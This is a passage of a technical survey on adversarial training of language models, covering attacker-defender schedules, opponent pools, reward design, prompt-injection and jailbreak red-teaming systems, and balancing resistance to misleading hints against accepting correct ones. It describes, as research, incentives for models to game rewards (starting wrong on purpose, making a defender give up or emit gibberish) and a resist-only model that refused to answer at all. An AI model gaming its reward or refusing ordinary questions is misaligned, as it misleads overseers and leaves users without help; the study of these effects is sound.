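A warm start can also make the generator too strong at first. AdvGRPO's attacker won most of the early encounters, and the two models' rewards took around 500 steps to level out. If the answerer fails every attacked run at the start, it learns nothing from them, so the builder should stop the warm-up while the answerer still wins fairly often. A warm start doesn't prevent the generator from repeating one trick, either. AdvGRPO's attacks became less varied despite the warm start, and warm-up examples that all use the same trick would presumably make this worse.

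### Taking turns without going in circles

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the generator has two tricks, A and B, and the answerer can guard against only one of them at a time. The answerer wins if it guards against the trick that the generator uses. If each model trains only against its latest opponent, this happens:

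1. The generator uses A, so the answerer learns to guard against A.
2. The generator switches to B.
3. The answerer switches its guard to B.
4. The generator goes back to A, and the cycle starts again.

Every update improves the updated model's results, so both models appear from the log to be learning constantly, even though neither is making overall progress.

George Brown proposed a solution in 1951 called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the whole record of the other's moves. The answerer guards against whichever trick the generator has used more so far, and the generator uses whichever trick the answerer has guarded against less. If both start with A and choose A when tied, after 100 rounds the generator has used A 52 times and the answerer has guarded against it 55 times. After 1,000 rounds, both players' shares of A are within 2.5 percentage points of one half. An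 even split is the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these shares converge in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves.

The averages settle, but the moves keep alternating between longer and longer runs of A and of B, so a player that kept only its last move would still be easy to beat. Similarly, the last saved copy of a model may poorly represent a training run that has been cycling.

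The same game shows what alternation does. Let the generator use A with probability ½ + x, and let the answerer guard against A with probability ½ + y. The answerer then wins with probability ½ + 2xy. Each model takes small gradient steps, here with a step size of 0.1:

- new x = x − 0.2y
- new y = y + 0.2x

If both models update at once, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 2% per step, doubling about every 35 steps, until the probabilities hit their limits. If they alternate, so that the answerer's update uses the new x, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. They need some form of averaging to settle.

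Language models don't have to circle like this, because an answerer can learn to resist both A and B, and the right answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on how often the generator uses each trick. Circling becomes a risk when the answerer forgets how to resist A while training on B. Keeping old attacks in the training data directly counters this forgetting.

Kirchner and colleagues use a schedule that resembles fictitious play on one side, because the verifier responds to the average of past provers while the prover responds only to the current verifier. In each round they restart both models from their initial weights, train the verifier, and then train the prover against it. Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. It combines solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with an equal share for each earlier round and equal numbers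 of right and wrong solutions from each prover. The two models also train on separate halves of the problems.

Restarting prevents one bad round from permanently damaging either model. But the prover has to learn to mislead from scratch every time. The newest attacks also make up a shrinking share of the data, falling to a fifth when five provers contribute equally. Kirchner and colleagues' method worked, but they didn't compare this schedule with one that carries the weights over, so it's unclear how much restarting contributed.

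There is little evidence on how long each turn should be. AdvGRPO normally gives each model 10 steps before switching. Switching after every step instead produced differences well within the noise, as the table above shows. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, update both models together at every step. They argue that long alternating phases are inefficient and can be unstable, but they didn't run an alternating version for comparison.

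Their system, AdvGame, does provide strong evidence for averaging. Its attacker rewrites harmless and harmful requests, and its defender should help with the harmless ones and respond to the harmful ones with related but safe information. Instead of sampling text from the latest models, the program samples it from a moving average of each model's weights:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights

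When Paulus and colleagues sampled from the latest models instead, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. These are large effects, but the researchers give only one result for each version. They suggest that training on the latest model's output makes each model overfit to recent changes.

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate, which usually means keeping 95% of the old average at each step. Weights from 14 steps ago would then count about half as much as the latest ones. But their formula as written keeps only 5% of the old average, so it barely averages. Anyone copying the method should check which version the code uses.

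### Choosing the opponents

Averaging over past models doesn't help much if all of them have the same weakness. In early experiments for *GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, attackers that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. This encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weakness.

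It also has to be able to tell the defenders apart. Suppose there are three defenders and three tricks, with these success rates:

| | Trick A | Trick B | Trick C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Defender 2 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Defender 3 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

An attacker that doesn't know which defender it faces does best by always using trick A or always using trick B, and wins 27% of the time. One that can identify its opponent uses all three tricks and wins 57% of the time. A varied pool of defenders therefore produces varied attacks only if the attacker has some information about its opponent. OpenAI's attacker gets this information by trying drafts on the defender before it submits a final one. In a question-answering system, the generator could see a few of the current answerer's solutions, or just a label identifying it.

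*GPT-Red* tested an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders. Attacks it had found for one defender often failed against the others, which is good evidence that it had learned to tailor them. However, the paper gives no figures comparing the variety of attacks with one defender and with several.

Training only the defender against a frozen attacker takes less compute than training both, but works less well. OpenAI's researchers compared three attackers: a frozen model with a prompt, the same kind of model with the ability to refine its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Defenders that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Paulus and colleagues also found that training the attacker helped. When their attacker learned only to write in the right format, the success rate of attacks on the defender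 rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, though it barely changed on HarmBench (4.7% to 5.1%). When OpenAI's researchers froze the defender and trained only the attacker, the attacker did well mainly against that defender and was more likely to repeat one strategy.

The full version of GPT-Red used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. The researchers also mixed ordinary tasks into the attacker's training to keep it good at following instructions. This is a sensible precaution for any generator, since one that loses its mathematical ability will write poor mathematical hints.

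A pool of opponents takes fewer resources to build if it consists of saved copies of the two models being trained. *CoER*, from September 2026, keeps one such pool for the attacker and one for the defender. In some runs, the current attacker faces the current defender, and both learn. In others, one current model faces a saved opponent, and only the current model learns. The program periodically refreshes the pools, using the copies' rewards to choose which to keep.

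The researchers tested this design by changing which role faced saved opponents, while keeping the total share of runs with saved opponents the same. Safe completion is the share of test cases in which the defender finished the user's task without carrying out the planted instruction. The last column shows the attacker's success rate against the untrained defender.

| Who faces saved opponents | Safe completion | Attacker's success |
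|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.7% | – |
| Defender only | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 54.1% | 65.7% |

The defender's gain of 2.4 points is small, given that each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,187 test cases, and each version was trained only once. The benefit to the attacker looks more reliable, at least when the attacker itself faces saved defenders.

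Zhang, Xiao and colleagues later used the saved attackers against two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models completed the task safely, and fine-tuned the defender on these examples. The defender's safe completion rate reached 75.4%, compared with 65.0% when the stronger models had faced only fixed attacks, with the same amount of data and training. Most of the system's final improvement came from this stage, so the result depends on having models that already handle the attacks better than the defender does. Someone training one of the best available models may not have access to a stronger one.

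The builder can often save old hints and documents instead of the models that wrote them. Replaying them doesn't require running a generator, and it still exposes the answerer to old tricks. But saved text can't adapt to the answerer, so it should supplement the current generator rather than replace it.

### Sharing weights between the two roles

One model with two prompts takes half the memory of two models, and anything it learns about mathematics in one role is available in the other. But learning to mislead may interfere with learning to answer. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this caused the fall in the helpful prover's accuracy late in each round, but they didn't train a helpful prover with its own weights to test this.

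Sharing weights between the helpful and sneaky roles also makes other results harder to interpret. The sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. This could have meant that the verifier was improving, or that training the helpful role was slowing the sneaky role's learning. New provers trained from scratch with their own weights also needed more steps against later verifiers, so sharing wasn't the whole explanation.

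In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues train the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that sharing weights entangles the two objectives and may make the attacks less varied. One version of AdvGame is close to the safety game of Liu and colleagues (*Chasing Moving Targets*), which shares weights. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against AdvGame's version and 41.1% against the shared model. On HarmBench the rates were much closer, at 14.9% and 16.8%. AdvGame's version also used a different reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the weights.

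*Seirênes* shares weights without any obvious harm, perhaps because its updates keep the different kinds of training data apart. Zhang and colleagues maintain three queues, one each for clean attempts, attempts with a hint, and the hints themselves. After removing data with no useful signal, the program adds what is left to the queues. It updates the model from a queue once that queue holds enough:

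- 128 questions with eight clean attempts each
- 128 question-and-hint pairs with eight attempts each
- 256 hints

The queues fill at different speeds. Each step covers 256 questions, so if 30% of them produce both right and wrong clean attempts, the clean-attempt queue gains 77 questions per step and triggers an update about every 1.7 steps. If 60% of the 512 hints change the success rate, the hint queue fills in less than one step. If all the data shared one batch, the kind that passed the filter most often would dominate the update.

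Queues can also hold data for too long. An attempt from many updates ago is weak evidence of what the current model would do, so the program discards attempts more than three updates old. The queues and the age limit may well contribute to the system's long stable run, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by removing either one.

The rule for retiring mastered questions removed about half of the training set by step 206. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it saved 33.9% of computation over the whole run. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that time falls in proportion to the number of questions, whereas the longest response in a batch largely determines how long the batch takes.

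They compared the rule with a simpler one that ignores hints and retires a question once the model has solved every clean attempt. When retested without hints, the model solved questions retired under their rule 98.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the simpler rule. It solved 1.2% of the questions retired under the simpler rule less than half the time, but no question retired under their rule had a success rate that low. This shows that their rule is better at identifying questions the model has mastered, but not that retiring them improves training. It would be prudent to return a small sample of retired questions to each batch, because otherwise the program can't detect whether the answerer has forgotten them.

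### Controlling each update

A KL penalty can stabilise training as well as discourage strange text. In the matching-pennies example, suppose each step also pulls x and y 5% of the way back to zero, which is roughly what a KL penalty does when the reference model splits its choices evenly. The two values then spiral inward instead of outward, and their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by 3% per step, even when both models update at once.

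However, the penalty makes the models settle somewhere between the equilibrium and the reference models. If the generator's reference model uses A 90% of the time, the same penalty leaves the generator using A 52% of the time and the answerer guarding against it 59% of the time. With a penalty four times as strong, both figures are 70%. A weak penalty therefore does little harm in this game, but a strong one preserves much of the generator's initial bias towards A.

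Kirchner and colleagues, AdvGRPO and AdvGame all use a KL penalty, and none reports a version without it. *Seirênes* has no KL penalty and trained stably for 699 updates. A small penalty is a reasonable precaution but doesn't seem essential.

Training only on samples that succeeded is a more cautious kind of update. Wang and colleagues, whose Critic-Discernment Game rewards critiques for turning right answers wrong, discard every sample that scores below a threshold and fine-tune on the rest as ordinary text. After each round they retrain the original model on the selected samples from that round and earlier ones. The answerer's data contain 10,000 examples each of answering correctly at first, resisting a misleading critique and accepting a helpful one. Fixing these counts lets the builder set the balance between the three skills, which would otherwise depend on how often each kind of success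 occurred.

These updates are gentle because they never directly lower the probability of a failed sample. Wang and colleagues found the method more stable than the two alternatives they considered. But it is a poor fit for a generator that rarely succeeds, and it discards failed attempts, even though such attempts helped the generator in *SPC*.

AdvGame instead trains both models with DPO, which learns from pairs of samples. A judge picks the better sample in each pair, which is easier than giving each one an accurate score. In an ablation, the judge scored each sample separately and the program ranked them by score. Successful attacks rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. The rewards during training looked better than with pairwise judging because they came from a different kind of judge. A system that marks answers against a key doesn't need such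 a judge, so this result matters mainly for open-ended tasks.

AdvGame's reward is also non-zero-sum. If the attacker won whenever the defender failed, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Paulus and colleagues therefore reward it only for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. *CoER* uses a similar idea with explicit payoffs:

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
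|---|---|---|
| Defender carries out the planted instruction | 1 | −1 |
| Defender resists but fails the user's task | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Defender resists and completes the task | 0.05 | 1 |

The attacker gets the 0.05 for writing its attack in a valid format. It gains nothing by merely making the defender give up, and the defender still has a reason to finish the task. The equivalent for a question-answering system is to reward the generator when the answering model gives a definite wrong answer, but not when it refuses or gives an unreadable response. This is sensible, but neither group compared its reward with a zero-sum one with everything else kept the same.

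Studies disagree about which learning algorithm works best. Paulus and colleagues found group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) unstable, while *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports stable training with it in every version. In *CoER*, a defender trained against fixed attacks reached 46.7% safe completion with PPO, an older method in which a second network predicts the reward, and 36.9% with GRPO. Each GRPO step also took seven to eight times as long. These systems differ in many ways, so a builder should test the algorithm on the task at hand instead of relying on a general ranking.

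AdvGRPO also uses GDPO, an existing method for training with several rewards. Suppose the generator gets one reward for lowering the answerer's accuracy and another, from a judge, for plausibility. Against a robust answerer, the accuracy drops are tiny, so the plausibility scores dominate the sum. GDPO normalises each reward within its group before adding them, then rescales the totals across the batch. For four hints, the table compares adding the rewards directly with normalising each one first, leaving out the final rescaling.

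| Hint | Accuracy drop | Plausibility | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.2 | −1.29 | −2.06 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.3 | −0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them makes hint 3 more probable, even though that hint does nothing, and hint 4 less probable, even though that hint does the most damage. Normalising the rewards before adding them reverses both results. In the removal test above, adding first gave a worse average on all four test sets, but the differences were again close to the noise.

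Separate normalisation can seriously distort the reward when the answerer is robust. If the answerer makes a single chance error on one hint in a group and none on the others, normalisation scales that error up until it counts as much as a real difference in plausibility. The remedy is to use more attempts per hint, or to skip the accuracy reward when its spread is no larger than chance would produce. The validity check should be a condition for receiving any reward, not a term in the sum, because otherwise an invalid hint could still score well by lowering accuracy enough.

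## Training the answerer to resist misleading material and still use good material

The generator can earn a reward only while its hints affect the answerer's answers. If every hint in training is misleading, the answerer's best policy is to solve each question as if the hint weren't there. Its attacked runs then look like its clean runs, so the accuracy drop averages zero and the generator learns nothing. The log would look the same if the answerer had learned to evaluate each hint and reject the bad ones. But an answerer that ignores every hint hasn't learned to tell good ones from bad, and after training it will ignore good hints and correct documents too.

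### When ignoring everything pays

Suppose an answerer gets 60% of questions right unaided, 90% if it trusts a helpful hint and 20% if it trusts a misleading one. If m is the share of hints that are misleading, its accuracy is:

- trusting every hint: 0.9(1 − m) + 0.2m = 0.9 − 0.7m
- ignoring every hint: 0.6
- trusting only the helpful hints: 0.9(1 − m) + 0.6m = 0.9 − 0.3m

An answerer that can't tell the hints apart has to choose between the first two. Ignoring the hints is better when 0.9 − 0.7m < 0.6, or when m is above 0.3/0.7, about 43%.

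| Misleading hints | Trust all | Ignore all | Trust only the helpful | Gain from judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 43% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The last column shows the advantage of perfect judgement over the better of the two blanket policies. This advantage is largest at the threshold, so a designer who wants to train judgement should mix helpful and misleading hints in roughly that proportion.

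A lopsided mix does more harm to real answerers because they start with imperfect judgement. If a share m of the hints is misleading, and the answerer accepts a share a of helpful hints and a share b of misleading ones, its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.3a(1 − m) − 0.4bm. With equal numbers of each kind, using the hints raises accuracy as long as a is more than 1.33 times b. With 90% misleading, a has to be more than 12 times b. An answerer that starts out only twice as likely to accept a helpful hint as a misleading one would therefore learn to ignore all hints before its judgement could improve.

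The threshold also falls as the answerer gets better on its own, because good hints help it less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that, on health questions, Llama 3 8B scored 81.6% with no document, 93.9% with a helpful one and 0.4% with one written to deceive. If the model couldn't tell the documents apart, it would do best to ignore them once more than 13% were deceptive.

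### Rewarding right answers with and without hints

Rewarding the answerer only for right answers on attacked runs protects neither its performance on clean questions nor its use of good material. *Seirênes* deals with the first problem by adding a separate loss for clean runs:

- clean loss = −J(attempts without a hint)
- robustness loss = −average of J(attempts with one hint), over hints and questions

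J is the objective of group relative policy optimisation. Each group contains attempts at the same question with the same hint, so the program never compares an attempt made with a strong hint to one made with a weak hint.

Training on attacked attempts seems to teach the answerer something that extra clean attempts don't. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions for 40 hours on the same hardware. Two used a standard method with 8 or 24 clean attempts per question, and the third used *Seirênes*, with 8 clean and 16 attacked attempts. *Seirênes* reached the highest final accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

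However, because all the hints are misleading, an answerer can minimise both losses by always ignoring them. This does little harm on a mathematics problem that contains everything needed to solve it, but it would do much more on a question that depends on a document. Nothing in the losses rewards the answerer for continuing to read hints, although Zhang and colleagues' answerer evidently still read them, since hints kept lowering its success rate during their long run.

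### Tying the attacked answer to the clean one

*ATM* trains an answerer that needs its documents. Its attacked list, D′, contains the original retrieved documents, D, as well as the fabrications, in shuffled order. Zhu and colleagues use this loss:

loss = −log P(key | question, D′) + α × KL[P(· | question, D) ‖ P(· | question, D′)]

The first term rewards the answerer for matching the answer key despite the fabrications. The second penalizes it for changing its predicted answer tokens when the fabrications are present. This penalty compares the same model's predictions from two sets of documents, whereas the KL penalty described earlier compares a model with its frozen starting copy.

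If the program holds the clean prediction fixed, the two terms together train the answerer towards a blend of the key and that prediction. For a one-token key to which the answerer gives a probability p without fabrications, the loss is lowest when the probability with fabrications is:

(1 + αp) / (1 + α)

With α = 0.2, the clean prediction makes up a sixth of the blend, and with α = 0.5 it makes up a third. The term steadies the answerer when its clean prediction is good, but pulls it towards the same mistake when that prediction is wrong. If the program doesn't hold the clean prediction fixed, the answerer can also reduce the penalty by making its clean prediction worse.

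The size of α made a large difference on Natural Questions. Before adversarial training, 46.26% of the answers exactly matched the key.

| α | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.21 | 46.88 | 48.06 |
| 0.1 | 50.98 | 53.39 | 52.97 |
| 0.2 | 49.53 | 54.21 | 53.74 |
| 0.5 | 45.52 | 44.36 | 41.70 |

At iteration 2, α = 0.2 beat α = 0 by 7.3 points here, 3.6 on WebQuestions and 1.0 on TriviaQA. The best value probably depends on how often the clean prediction is right, so it would need tuning for each task.

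Keeping the real documents in the list gives the answerer an incentive to keep reading, but the loss penalises any change that an added document makes to the answer. This is correct for fabrications. If the designer also added helpful documents, the KL term would penalise the answerer for learning from them, so runs that include them should use only the first term.

CARL uses a different method to make the answerer read the documents. Liu and colleagues train the answerer to pick out the relevant document from among the distractors. With four distractors, an answerer that ignores the text would be right a fifth of the time. But every set contains a relevant document, so this loss doesn't teach the answerer to reject all the documents when none is useful.

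### Paying for both kinds of good judgement

The Critic-Discernment Game (CDG) rewards the answerer for keeping a right solution under misleading criticism and for correcting a wrong one after helpful criticism:

reward = [first right] × ([revised right] + η) + [first wrong] × [revised right]

The bonus η makes the first route worth more, because Wang and colleagues consider it harder. It also keeps the answerer from gaining by giving a wrong first solution on purpose. Suppose the answerer resists misleading critics 80% of the time and makes use of helpful ones 90% of the time. Without the bonus, a right first solution would earn 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.9, so the bonus has to exceed 0.1 to remove the incentive to start wrong. In practice, Wang and colleagues' filter keeps only right first attempts for training, which has the same effect.

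In this game the critic misleads whenever the answerer's solution is correct, so an answerer that solves 85% of the questions gets misleading criticism 85% of the time and could do well by never changing its answer. Training on equal numbers of examples of resisting and correcting removes most of that incentive. However, the reward always makes the critic helpful when the solution is wrong, so the answerer never trains on bad advice about a wrong solution.

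To test the result, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 10,000 examples of self-checking, then told them to check their answers step by step. The table gives the change in accuracy after the check, in percentage points.

| Critics in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Misleading only | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Helpful only | −1.2 | −0.5 |
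| Both | +0.7 | +1.4 |

Trained with both critics, the model changed less than half as many of its right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K as before, and it corrected wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained with only one kind of critic either relies too much on criticism or disregards it. The results support using both critics, but they fit this explanation less well. On GSM8K, training with either critic alone was slightly better than training with neither. And a model that disregarded every request to reconsider would score 0 on this test, but the model trained with only the misleading critic scored −3.0, so that critic didn't simply teach it to ignore criticism.

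A reward can also penalize changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), several models debate, and an action decides whether one model sees another's message. The action earns +2*a* if a wrong answer becomes right and −2*a* if a right answer becomes wrong, where *a* grows in later rounds. If the answer is already right, not seeing the message earns +*a*. CDG gives no reward in either case of failure, so apart from the bonus, it treats making a right answer wrong the same as failing to correct a wrong one.

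### Does training with helpful hints make a model gullible?

Several methods add helpful hints to reinforcement learning to help the model make progress on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues compared three models trained this way with *Seirênes* and with the untrained four-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Flash wrote distracting text for three sets of questions, and the table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost.

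| Training | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Elementary science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.96 | 9.39 | 19.03 | 10.46 |
| Helpful hints (SAGE) | 4.34 | 7.54 | 19.62 | 10.50 |
| Helpful hints (Scaf-GRPO) | 3.57 | 9.12 | 19.03 | 10.57 |
| Helpful hints (InT) | 7.39 | 8.25 | 17.92 | 11.19 |
| Misleading hints (*Seirênes*) | 3.05 | 4.91 | 16.21 | 8.06 |

Zhang and colleagues say the results are consistent with helpful hints making a model more trusting, but don't establish it. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the differences in the averages are small and come entirely from school mathematics. On the other two sets combined, all three models trained with helpful hints lost slightly less than the untrained one. There is better evidence that adversarial training helped, except on school mathematics, where *Seirênes* did no better than the untrained model. The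 comparison also lacks a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without hints, which might have become more robust as well.

These tests contain no helpful hints, so they can't show whether *Seirênes* also made the model more likely to ignore good ones. Work on retrieved documents suggests this is a real risk. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% with a misleading document. Some existing defences recovered many of the lost answers but made the model substantially less accurate when the document was right.

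### Balancing resistance and acceptance

The clearest test of one-sided training comes from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with prompts that told each model to argue in a particular style or to be receptive or resistant. At every turn the program sampled several replies and continued the conversation from each, which produced a tree. It scored a reply by the right answers it led to:

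score = [reply gives the right answer] + sum of the scores of the replies that follow it

A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to a right answer later. The researchers paired better and worse replies to the same turn and trained on the pairs with DPO. Examples of resisting were more common, so they discarded some to balance the two kinds.

They then tested each model on conversations in which half the arguments pushed it from a right answer to a wrong one and half did the reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over three runs.

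| Model | Training | Should resist | Should accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
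| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only to resist lowered the overall score of all three models, while balanced training raised it by 11 to 18 points. With balanced training, Mistral resisted misleading material less than it did with resist-only training, and accepted good material less than it did with no training. Both Llama models were best at both resisting and accepting with balanced training. The 70B model resisted poorly after resist-only training because some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all.

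The resist-only model's low starting accuracy would be easy to miss in a log of accuracy drops. When asked "Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%. The balanced model's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.4%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at what made the balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities it assigned to the old and proposed answers predicted 96% of its decisions. Once the analysis included these probabilities, whether the proposed answer was right made no significant difference. This is sensible behaviour for a model with good general knowledge, but a generator could exploit it by finding falsehoods the model already considers likely. The model may also reject true answers that it considers unlikely.

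No source tests a range of mixes to find the best one. An equal mix worked for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a paper on models that listen to audio, used three examples of resisting misleading feedback for every one of self-correction. The calculation at the start of this section is a reason to estimate the threshold from the answerer's own success rates and update it as they change.

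### Where the models differ

A model can learn to accept corrections without seeing many of them in training, if the training improves its reasoning. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a method called SMART in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. It trains the model on challenges to right answers and on questions that contain false claims. It rewards each reasoning step by how much the step reduces uncertainty about the right answer, and gives a further reward for ending with that answer.

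To test for over-suspicion, Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models that had practised disagreeing with false claims accepted 27% to 47% of these suggestions, depending on the model. The rate was 36% to 50% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 65% to 80% with SMART. SMART was also the best at resisting false claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions containing a false claim was 11.5% before training, 21.6% after practice in disagreeing and 50.3% with SMART. There is no acceptance rate for the untrained models without special prompting, so it is unclear how much the other methods reduced acceptance. Still, the result shows that a training set full of misleading claims doesn't have to produce a model that rejects everything.

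The same training can also affect models very differently. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) fine-tuned six models, each on 400 examples of questions where models had given in to persuasion. They compared this with instructing the models to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model was not talked out of a right answer.

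| Model | Before | With the instruction | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning barely helped the two Llama models, and in the top three rows the instruction alone produced most of the improvement. The 70-billion-parameter Llama improved less than the seven-billion-parameter Mistral, so size doesn't explain the pattern. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models by training only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's lead. They trained only for resistance and didn't measure whether the models still accepted correct arguments, so the model that scored 98.6% may also reject correct arguments.

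### Leaving room to reconsider

How long the answerer may think before it replies also affects what it learns. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted changes in both directions. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then:

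change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge raises accuracy when a, the model's initial accuracy, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected many more wrong answers (43.2%) and abandoned somewhat more right ones (13.6%), and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. OLMo-2 7B gained less from longer replies on the same questions. On a set of science questions, it lost 1.2 points even with full replies, but that loss was within the noise.

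A short reply limit can also keep the generator from finding a weakness in the answering model. OLMo never changed its answer when it had to answer immediately, but it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers when allowed full replies. Training that scored only immediate answers would give every critique a reward of zero, and the model would appear robust.

Short replies also make it harder to train the answerer to resist misleading arguments while still correcting its wrong answers. Lee added a fixed vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it keep its answers, again without letting it reason. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't improve. Attacked runs should therefore be long enough for the answerer to check the argument.

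By the same formula, a challenge improves a robust answerer's accuracy only if the answerer abandons very few of its right answers. If 98% of its first answers are right and it corrects 43% of the wrong ones when challenged, it must abandon fewer than 0.9% of the right ones.

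## Testing whether the answerer became more robust

A falling success rate for the generator looks like growing robustness in the answerer. But the rate depends on both models, so it also falls when the generator gets worse. Running saved copies of the two models against each other separates these causes. Suppose this gives the following success rates for the generator:

| | Early answerer | Late answerer |
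|---|---|---|
| Early generator | 30% | 25% |
| Late generator | 10% | 8% |

The training log would show only that the generator's success rate at misleading the answerer fell from 30% to 8%. But the early generator still misleads the late answerer 25% of the time, so the answerer has improved only slightly. Most of the fall happened because the generator became worse at misleading both the early and the late answerer.

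Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, saw this happen with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They trained it for nine rounds against an adversary that learned to exploit its mistakes. The versions from rounds 5, 6 and 8 seemed hard to beat because their own adversaries did poorly against them, but the adversary from round 9 beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that those versions were no more robust than the last one.

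The generator may also have narrowed its range of attacks. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker to make another model comply with harmful requests, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. By the end of training, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words, and attacks on the same topic were about half as different from one another as at the start. The results were similar against a frozen defender. Attacks with other openings still worked about half the time, although the attacker rarely wrote them by then. If a defender learned to resist only the common opening, the attacker's success rate would drop sharply while many other attacks still worked. Tava ran each condition only once. Narrowing also isn't inevitable, since Liu and colleagues found that the attackers in their safety game became more varied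 than the untrained model.

An easy check is to test the generator's material on a fixed outside model throughout training. If the generator keeps misleading that model at the same rate but misleads the answerer less often, it probably hasn't weakened, though it may be producing a narrower range of material.

### Five tests of a frozen answerer

The next table lists five tests to run once training has stopped.

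| Source of the misleading material | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generators and their saved material | The answerer has forgotten old tricks, or only the latest generator is weak | Tricks that no earlier generator used |
| New generators trained against the frozen answerer | The original generator was stuck | Tricks that the same reward doesn't favour |
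| Generators with a different reward | The answerer resists only what one reward produces | Tricks that trained generators seldom find |
| People | People can easily find weaknesses that the generators missed | Rare errors |
| Naturally misleading material | The answerer resists only artificial attacks | Weaknesses that only a deliberate attack exposes |

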